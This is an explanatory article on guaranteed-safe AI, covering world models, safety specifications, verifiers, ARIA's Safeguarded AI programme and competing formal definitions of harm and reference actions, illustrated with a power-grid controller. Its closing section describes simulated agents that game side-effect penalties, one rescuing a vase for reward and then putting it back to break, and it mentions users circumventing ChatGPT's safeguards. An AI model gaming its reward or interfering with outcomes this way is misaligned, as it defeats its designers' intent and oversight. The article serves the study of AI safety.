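# Definitions of harm and acceptable-risk thresholds in guaranteed-safe AI

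## What a guaranteed-safe AI system proves, and what people must decide first

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the system will keep to a written rule, or a proven ceiling on the probability that it will break the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name and argued that several research programmes had converged on the same three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states formally which behaviours or effects are acceptable. A verifier is an algorithm that proves that the system satisfies the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

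The guarantee depends on a description of the world and a statement of what is acceptable, both of which must come from outside the proof. Even with a flawless proof, a system can protect the wrong thing, or protect the right thing but leave more risk than the people exposed to it would accept.

The usual alternative is testing, but a test that finds no fault shows little about the faults nobody looked for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer the example of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to have to show with numbers that their systems are safe enough, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do.

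### How the three components produce a guarantee

A world model for a power grid would cover demand, generators, lines, weather, and what happens after a breaker opens. It has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. With Bayesian uncertainty, engineers can put a probability on an event, such as a transformer failing in a storm, because they have records. With Knightian uncertainty, such as what a saboteur will try, nobody has a defensible probability, so the model can only list the possibilities and the verifier must check every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian, since an accurate model of a person would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

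A specification differs from the reward functions developers often use to train AI systems because a system must be able to satisfy it completely, after which the pressure to optimise stops. A reward can grow without limit, so there may always be more to gain by optimising further. Engineers routinely write such specifications for collision avoidance in robots, but a rule like "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify because people disagree about borderline cases.

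Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check), and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the verifier can report, after a finite run, how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. This difference is important to the approach because it lets an untrusted AI system search for the proof.

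*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes how the parts would work together. Experts and AI assistants write the world model and the specification, and humans audit every change. A training process then produces a controller that is easy to verify. Another AI system searches for a proof certificate, a piece of evidence that the controller meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks it. The controller goes into service only after passing this check. While it runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over, because running without a controller is often unsafe, as it would be for a power grid.

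Little of this exists yet for the most capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists systems "guaranteed to meet their specifications" as a research area. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) reviewed work on agents built from large language models and found none with a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Run-time monitoring was the most mature method, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches, and Dantas identifies specification as the bottleneck.

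### The formal definition and its open set

An appendix to the 2024 paper contains the formal version, Definition B.1. It has four ingredients:

- A policy π takes the observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A set with one member expresses Bayesian uncertainty alone; a larger set leaves room for the Knightian kind.
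- A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a value in [0, 1].
- A verifier V<sub>ψ</sub> takes the same pair and computes or estimates ψ(π, m). Its output is a set of values, for example a range within which the true value lies.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩ in which V<sub>ψ</sub>(π, m) lies in "some permissible set".

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open the set that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and they don't say who should choose it or on what grounds. Taken literally, their definition allows the set to be all of [0, 1], in which case every policy would pass. Some openness is reasonable, since no single set could suit both a car and a medical device. But a system can then meet the formal definition and still be as dangerous as its designers allow.

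Definition 3.1, the informal version in the body of the paper, partly fills the gap. It has three conditions. The specification must encode societal risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Because collective deliberation is only an ideal, a system can meet this definition even if one engineer picks the risk criteria alone. B.1 omits the ideal altogether.

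### A power grid, and six choices

In a hypothetical case, an AI controller runs a regional power grid. When a line fails and demand exceeds supply, it may disconnect a district to prevent a wider blackout. Its specification requires that the probability that a hospital loses power for over 30 minutes in a year be at most 1 in 10,000. The setting is plausible, since the British research funder ARIA gave grid balancing as one of two example applications in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

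In the terms of Definition B.1, let ψ be the lowest probability, across everything the world model allows, that the year passes without such an outage. The permissible set is then [0.9999, 1]. Suppose the verifier returns a range from 0.9997 to 0.99995. On the natural reading, the controller fails because part of that range is below the limit, although the true value of ψ may be above it. If people decided to tolerate more risk and lowered the limit to 0.999, the same controller would pass on the same calculation, with no change to the grid.

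That limit is the most visible human choice in the specification, but five others stand around it.

Someone first had to decide what counts as harm. The rule sets a 30-minute limit on power cuts at hospitals. Most hospitals have generators, so a 40-minute cut may injure nobody, and a ten-minute cut can kill a patient if the generator fails to start. The rule uses outages as a stand-in for injury because a grid model can predict them.

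People must also choose a reference action, the alternative against which the effects of the system's action are compared. Suppose the controller disconnects a district with a hospital in it, and the whole region, including that hospital, would otherwise have lost power. The rule as worded counts the hospital's outage as harm either way. In an example specification by Dalrymple, the reference action is doing nothing. A person counts as harmed only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, and the probability that anyone suffers such harm must stay below 1 in 10,000. This outage does not count as harm under that wording. A regulator might prefer to compare the controller with a competent human operator, and could get a different answer.

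Gaps in coverage are easier to overlook because they are harms that nobody wrote down. The rule does not cover patients on ventilators at home, water pumps or traffic lights. The controller could also cut off the same poor district every time and still satisfy the specification.

The rule also settles a trade-off because it is a hard constraint, meaning that no benefit elsewhere can justify a higher risk to hospitals. If the only way to reduce that risk from 1.1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 is to leave fifty thousand homes without heating for a winter night, the rule requires it. The alternative is a weighted cost, for which somebody has to assign each harm a number so that the controller can trade one against another.

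Even a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk that "a hospital" loses power is ambiguous, because it could apply to all the hospitals in the region together or to each one separately. With twenty hospitals, the second reading allows a yearly risk of up to 1 in 500 that at least one loses power, twenty times what the first allows. The risk also accumulates over time, so 1 in 10,000 per year becomes about 0.3% over thirty years.

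Finally, it matters whom the designers asked. Residents of the district that loses power are harmed for the benefit of the rest of the region, and a survey of all customers would mostly reach people whom the controller protects.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proven for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given hour, it has about a 99.1% chance of holding for all 8,760 hours in a year. The remaining 0.9% is nearly ninety times the risk that the specification allows. An error in the model would not necessarily cut power to a hospital, but the proof would no longer apply. To reduce the chance of model error to the specification's limit, ε would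 have to fall to about one in 88 million per hour. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that designers can build such doubts into the model, where the verifier will take them into account, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right, but someone must still estimate ε and decide how cautious the estimate should be.

### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

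Safety engineers have treated value judgments as part of the meaning of "safety" for half a century, so guaranteed-safe AI did not introduce them. The classic source is William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the product of a study under the US National Academy of Sciences. Davis (1976), in the *Physics Today* editorial *Public safety*, concluded from it that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. On this view, a thing is safe when the public or its representatives decide that its risk is acceptable.

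The international standards bodies adopted the same division of labour. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". It treats evaluating a risk as an empirical scientific activity, separate from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and tells committees to review the tolerable level as technology and knowledge improve. It also advises against using "safe" as an adjective, as the name "guaranteed-safe AI" does, because the public tends to take it as a promise of no risk at all. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

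*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the definition to AI, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Habli calls acceptability a social notion, not a technical one, and holds that before judging it, people must settle who has to find the risk acceptable and what else they should take into account. For the grid, a risk acceptable to the region may not be acceptable to the district, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 looks better if the risk under the old human-run grid was 1 in 1,000. Habli also goes further than the 1990 guide and describes risk itself as a social construct, because people must judge uncertain data and uncertain use before they can report any probability.

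Under this definition, an experimental drug could count as safe because a dying patient gladly accepts its risks, even though nobody would ordinarily call it safe. The patient is weighing the drug's benefits, which the everyday meaning of safety leaves out. So perhaps safety should mean only a low probability of serious loss. That would loosen the tie between safety and acceptability, but people would still have to decide which losses are serious and how low a probability is low enough. The grid example would still need both the 30 minutes and the 1 in 10,000.

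### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to build guaranteed-safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, directed it and published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed safety limits, first in one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would lead to an international consensus under which rival developers would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

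He also saw a danger in a method for building AI that certifiably obeys arbitrary specifications, because the people affected might have had no say in those specifications. He proposed a "sociotechnical gate", a process in which groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment should go ahead.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations throughout the previous year. He now expected many of the capabilities he had meant to fund to arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA later dropped its planned second round of cyber-physical applications, the category that includes a grid controller, and moved its main effort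 to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Dalrymple has become technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with him, has taken over as director.

Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient. The new version keeps grid control as a possible later application and keeps the example specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

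Ammann is more direct about the human choices than the first version was. In the new thesis, specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and the open problem is how to make those choices informed and legitimate for the people they affect. Deliberation among stakeholders remains in the plan, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has funded six teams to work on such questions. Ammann replaces the gate and its go/no-go decisions with a standard for success, which is that specifications should come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is demanding, and the thesis contains no test for it. Ammann expects it to matter more over time because, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and humans will have to audit these most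 carefully.

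## Turning "harm" into a formula

The grid rule does not need the word "harm" because it names one measurable event, a power cut of over 30 minutes at a hospital. Designers of a system that acts in many kinds of situations cannot list every bad event in advance, so they would need a general definition of harm that a verifier can apply to cases nobody has thought of. Philosophers have looked for such a definition for decades without agreeing on one.

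Most formal definitions of harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened. This separates harm from bad luck. If a patient dies after an operation, the operation harmed her only if she would have been better off without it.

The account fails in cases of what philosophers call pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same harm if the first had not. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and on this account the heart attack did not harm him. Some acts also count as harm on this account even though they seem harmless. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and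 then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, so Batman has harmed him.

According to de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, Bradley considered this the most plausible account available but thought these two problems were fatal to it. In 2012 he called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Others have continued trying to define harm. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but limits it to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* defends a rival to both the counterfactual account and accounts based on causation. An engineer who wants to define harm in a specification therefore has to choose among disputed accounts.

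### A causal model with a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern answered Bradley with a formal definition of harm. In their 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, adopt a simplified version of it as "an appealing starting point" for safety specifications.

The definition is built on a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. To find what would have happened under a different action, one changes the action in the model and recalculates every variable that depends on it. Beckers and colleagues add a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a default utility d, the level of wellbeing treated as normal in the situation.

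Causation in this definition is contrastive, meaning that action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′. The simplest test is to switch from x to x′ and see whether the outcome changes to o′, which lawyers call the but-for test. Batman's heart attack fails this test as a cause of his death, because without it the cannonball would have killed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a definition by Halpern that allows other variables to stay at their actual values during the switch. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we keep "the cannonball kills Batman" false and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

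An action x with outcome o then harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** the outcome is worse than the default, u(o) < d.
- **H2:** there are an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The harm is strict if condition H3 also holds, meaning that with nothing held fixed, the alternative x′ would have led to an outcome at least as good as o.

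Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so his default is life without them, and he has not fallen below it. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season. Then the default plausibly includes the clubs, and keeping them harms Robin. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. All these cases can have the same causal model and utilities and differ only in d.

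### Bob's car under two defaults

An autonomous car comes upon a stationary car on a highway. Its built-in standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. In such a case, the manufacturer allows the system either to steer into the safety fence or to do nothing. The car steers into the fence and injures Bob, though much less severely than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

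H2 holds. The two cars did not collide, and if we keep that fixed but change the action from steering to doing nothing, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, so whether it harmed Bob depends on H1.

With the default of 1 that Beckers and colleagues use, Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default, so the car harmed him. But the manufacturer could argue that a person eight seconds from a collision cannot expect to come away unhurt, and that a minor injury is the normal result, so d = 0.5. Since 0.5 is not below 0.5, H1 fails and the car did not harm Bob, even though the road, the car and the injury are the same. Beckers and colleagues defend a similar default elsewhere, in an example where Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. They find it reasonable to set the default at the utility of drowning, since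 getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty.

Even with a default of 1, the harm to Bob is not strict, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob disputes this, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third action and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. So whether the harm is strict depends on the actions in the model as well as the default.

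Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition leaves room for disagreement over the default. They imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but overlooks one patient's operable tumour. The family compares his death with what a human reader would probably have found, and the hospital compares it with what the best available policy could have achieved. Both sides may agree on every fact and causal link but disagree about the default. The formula makes that disagreement explicit, so they can argue about it directly. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia can also trace their dispute to the default.

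This is an improvement for a court, which sets the default after the event, for one person, with the facts known. A verifier needs the default before the system acts, for every situation in the world model. Beckers and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, d should be a function of context, but they offer no general method for choosing it. In their examples they pick the default whose verdict matches intuition, which works because readers already have an intuition about the case. Somebody would have to write the function for situations where nobody has an intuition yet, and the definition doesn't specify who should write it or whose idea of normal they should use.

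The simplified definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use brings back the old problem. It keeps the default utility but uses the but-for test for causation, which they say suffices for their purposes. By that test, Batman's heart attack is harmless again, and the car with two actions does not harm Bob, whatever the default, because its only alternative is worse. Nor does the grid controller harm a hospital's patients when it disconnects their district, if the hospital would have lost power anyway in a regional blackout. By the full definition, the controller strictly harms them, because the blackout did not in fact happen, and with that held fixed, the hospital keeps its power if the controller does nothing.

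The size of world models is another obstacle. Under Halpern's definition, deciding whether one event caused another is computationally intractable in general, and deciding whether an event did harm is at least as hard. Beckers and colleagues expect this to cause no trouble in practice because they think causal models of harm will have few variables, but a world model of a power grid would have thousands. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that implementing the definition of harm in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

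### Harm as a quantity

A specification that limits the probability or amount of harm needs a number, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, supply one. They replace the default utility with a default action ā, which is the reference action in the terms used for the grid. If a person in context x experiences outcome y after action a, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[max{0, U(ā, x, Y\*) − U(a, x, y)}],

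where U is the person's utility and Y\* is the outcome that would have followed from ā, given everything that actually happened. The maximum keeps only the possibilities in which the person would have done better under ā, so possible gains do not cancel possible losses.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a system that considers only outcomes cannot distinguish them. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. If the allergy is unrelated to natural resistance, half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues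 say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

They then prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the reference action. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore always accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a number someone must choose.

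The central result of Richens and colleagues concerns factual objectives, which depend only on what happened and not on what would have happened otherwise. Nearly all standard machine learning uses such objectives, including systems that learn from human feedback. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, the environment can change so that maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if developers retrain the system in the new environment. The proof assumes that there are at least two actions besides the reference action, and that the user cares about both the outcome and which action the system takes.

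The theorem is strong, but it proves only that a bad change exists, not how likely or realistic that change is, and "harmful" means harmful by their own formula. Their drug example better shows the practical stakes. Using trial data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day.

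Aversion to harm also differs from ordinary aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can multiply it by up to twenty, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. If the assistant penalises variance, it never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and may cancel the investment, because it does not distinguish swings in the market from losses it has caused. If it penalises harm instead, it never shrinks the investment, but it multiplies the stake by twenty when λ is below about 12 and takes the safe $10 when λ is higher, so a small change in λ can move it from the riskiest option to the safest.

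The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' definition can never count the default action as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug, the natural default is what the doctor did, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, not necessarily the morally right action, and that the baseline here should be giving no drug. This answers the example, but the modeller must then know which comparison to make before the formula is useful.

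Richens and colleagues counter with the case of a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's inaction caused the death, so by the definition of Beckers and colleagues he harmed a man he could not have saved. The grid controller case has the same logical structure, but the verdict seems less absurd there because the controller cut the power itself.

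Theft is a more damaging case for a safety specification. Bob has $1, Alice steals K dollars from him through his credit card, and a colleague gives him K dollars out of pity. If the default is the $1 Bob started with, he has not fallen below it, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. An AI system under this rule could take from people as long as someone else made up their losses.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by choosing which causal paths to count. They need this choice because two cases can have the same causal model even though only one involves harm. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob before a better thief can take $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. They count the theft as harm by ignoring its effect on the second thief, and judge that the shooter did not harm Bob by including the shooting's effect on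 the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller choose paths to get the result they want, though their own definition allows something similar through the choice of default.

For Bob's injury of 0.5, the three formulas give:

| Formula | Actions: fence or nothing | Alerting Bob also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, default 1 | Harm, but not strict | Strict harm |
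| Beckers and colleagues, default 0.5 | No harm | No harm |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, default 1 | No harm | Harm |
| Richens and colleagues | 0, compared with doing nothing | 0.5, compared with alerting Bob |

### Three tuberculosis treatments

Many statisticians use a simpler measure, the share of people whom an action leaves worse off than the alternative would have. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show how minimising this share can lead in a circle. They rank six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, give each a utility equal to its rank, and imagine randomised trials with these results:

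| Treatment | Worse outcome (utility) | Better outcome (utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

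A trial shows how each group fares but not how the same patient would have fared in the other group, so it gives only upper and lower bounds on the shares of patients who gain and lose. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics benefits the half of patients who recover, because recovery is better than either untreated outcome. Up to 1/6 more may gain by surviving with resistant disease when they would otherwise have died. So between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain, and between 1/3 and 1/2 lose. Under the rule "switch if at least as many gain as lose", the doctor switches to strong antibiotics. The bounds are the same for switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones, so the doctor switches again.

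But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are worse off on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, even though each of the two steps that led to this choice seemed to reduce harm. The rule counts how many people gain or lose and ignores how much, so sparing a patient side effects weighs as much as saving a life. Sawant and Stensrud built the example to show the problem as clearly as possible, but they also show that the circular ranking does not depend on an unusual pattern of individual responses.

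They instead favour "interventionist" harm, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Once the utilities are fixed, this ranking cannot be circular, and a randomised trial can measure it without guesses about individuals. By this standard, none of the three treatments is harmful. The proposal comes close to Bradley's, since it replaces harm with a more tractable notion, average wellbeing.

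It loses the distinction that Richens and colleagues set out to capture, because it rates their two treatments with 80% survival as equal even though one of them kills people who would have lived. Its ranking of treatments also depends on the utilities chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments.

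The circle arises only when the reference action changes, so keeping it fixed also removes the circle. If every treatment is compared with giving no treatment, each has a single harm rate, and weak antibiotics never look attractive. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) generalise this reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that preferences about what would have happened satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they are stated over the outcomes of all the available actions at once. Preferences can become circular when they are reduced to comparisons of realised outcomes that change with the options on offer. The same problem could affect a regulator who compares each new version of a controller only with the previous one. If the regulator approves each version because it helps at least as many people as it harms, the last version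 could be worse for most people than the first.

A consistent preference can still be unreasonable. Koch and colleagues discuss an objection by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who consider a choice between two guns in Russian roulette. A utility that gives half weight to lives saved by the safer gun favors the one with a 1/6 chance of death over the one with a 1/7 chance. Koch and colleagues respond by applying the same numbers to cash bail, which would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of defendants and cause one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to do damage than to fail to prevent it might reasonably release them all. The formula is therefore defensible for bail even though it is absurd for Russian roulette, and people have to tell such situations apart.

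### Harm rates in systems that learn

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) trains a system to maximise its outcome minus β times the harm rate, which is the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients can receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of 1/4. Someone has to set β, which determines how much of the total outcome the system will give up to lower the harm rate.

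The harm rate also depends on ρ, the correlation between how a person would do under one action and under the other. No one can measure ρ from data, because nobody experiences both actions. Suppose a treatment improves outcomes by one unit on average, and outcomes under either action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. By the formula of Li and colleagues, the harm rate is about 24% if ρ is 0 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. They recommend trying a plausible range of values of ρ, but a developer who reports the result for only one could make the same system look dangerous or safe.

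Decision-support tools raise the same difficulty. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that narrow an expert's options to a short list. Such a tool does harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with it. The paper's method keeps the average rate of such harm below a limit that the user sets. In data from two studies with human participants, less harm came with lower accuracy. Estimating the harm exactly requires an assumption that no experiment can verify, while a weaker assumption that experiments can test gives only bounds.

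Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, come closest to the kind of guarantee a safety specification calls for. They start from a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms 40% by the same amount. A system that maximises the average would treat everyone. Their method instead guarantees that the probability of treating someone who would have done better untreated is at most α, a limit chosen in advance. With data from a randomised experiment, the guarantee requires no model of how outcomes arise and no guess about ρ, because the method allows for the worst case. The guarantee covers only two-valued outcomes, such as survival and death, and only people drawn from the same population as the experiment.

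Jin and Egami point out that a system could also meet the limit by ignoring the evidence and treating each person with probability α. They reject this policy because it does so little good. Since the reference action is no treatment, a person who dies because the system withheld a cure never counts towards the harm rate.

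## Harm by acting and harm by failing to act

The example specification that Ammann keeps in ARIA's programme thesis uses doing nothing as its reference action, so it counts what a system makes worse but not what it fails to prevent. Jin and Egami's limit has the same gap.

Suppose a line fails on the power grid and the AI controller has a few minutes to respond. If it does nothing, there is a 30% chance of a regional blackout, which would injure 100 patients who rely on powered equipment at home. If it immediately disconnects one district, it will prevent a blackout, but the power cut will injure one of the 100 patients, who lives in that district. The limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, is again 1 in 10,000.

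Standing by passes because it is the reference action, so its probability of harm is zero by definition, even though it leads to 30 injuries on average. Disconnecting the district fails because its probability of harm is 70%, or 7,000 times the limit. Without the disconnection, there is a 30% chance that a blackout would have injured the patient anyway and a 70% chance that she would have been fine.

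The rule allows the controller to help in any way that leaves nobody worse off, but never requires it to help. It also forbids the controller from injuring one person to spare thirty.

### Four reference actions for one power failure

Now the controller has two more options. It could check a register of patients with equipment at home and disconnect a district where none of them live, but the search takes time and leaves a 1% chance of a blackout. Or it could pay factories to shut down, which leaves a 0.5% chance of a blackout.

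The verdict on each option depends on the reference action. Suppose human operators have no register and work slowly, so they disconnect the patient's district and still have a blackout 5% of the time. A fixed standard of care requires the controller to check the register first. The best available action, judged by expected injuries, is to pay the factories. For each option, the table gives the probability that somebody is injured who would have escaped injury under the reference action. It assumes that any blackout under a safer option would also have happened under a riskier one.

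| Controller's action | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with human practice | Compared with the standard of care | Compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 25% | 29% | 29.5% |
| Disconnect the patient's district | 70% | 0 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Check the register, disconnect another district | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Pay the factories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.01%, only values of zero pass. Using human practice as the reference reverses the first two verdicts. The controller may no longer stand by, but it may injure the patient, because the operators would have injured her too. This reference also carries over the operators' bad habits. Once the controller has replaced the operators, there will be no current human practice to compare it with, so somebody must decide whether to keep using the old record.

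The best available action is the strictest reference. It rules out checking the register, even though that is nearly as good as paying the factories. The verifier would have to search every possible action, and somebody would have to define "best". For example, paying the factories may no longer be the best option if they want £10 million to shut down.

A fixed standard of care avoids the search and allows anything at least as safe as the standard. It would be the easiest of the four to audit, but whoever writes it must foresee the situations it covers and revise it when better methods appear.

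Richens and colleagues suggest that the right comparison depends on the question. They would compare a medicine with a placebo to measure the harm it does, and a doctor's actions with standard clinical policy to judge whether the doctor was negligent. Both kinds of question apply to a grid controller. Before a region installs one, residents may want to know whether it will make them worse off than they are now. Once it is running the grid, they can reasonably ask whether it does its job competently, and comparing it with doing nothing does not answer that.

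Any reference action passes a relative limit when compared with itself. Paying the factories scores zero in the last column but still leaves a blackout risk fifty times the limit. Meeting a relative limit is therefore little evidence of absolute safety unless the reference action is itself safe.

### Baselines over time

A controller makes thousands of decisions a day, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Researchers who study side effects have examined this problem with agents, programs that learn by trial and error. They penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, so they need a baseline to measure the change from. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtracted β·d(s, s′) from the agent's reward, where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures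 the difference between them and β sets the size of the penalty. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

With a starting-state baseline, s′ is the world as the agent first found it. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so under two of the three difference measures the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

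An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another simulation, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. Under most versions of the penalty, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Similarly, a grid controller that behaved like this would cause a blackout it had already prevented, to return the grid to its baseline state.

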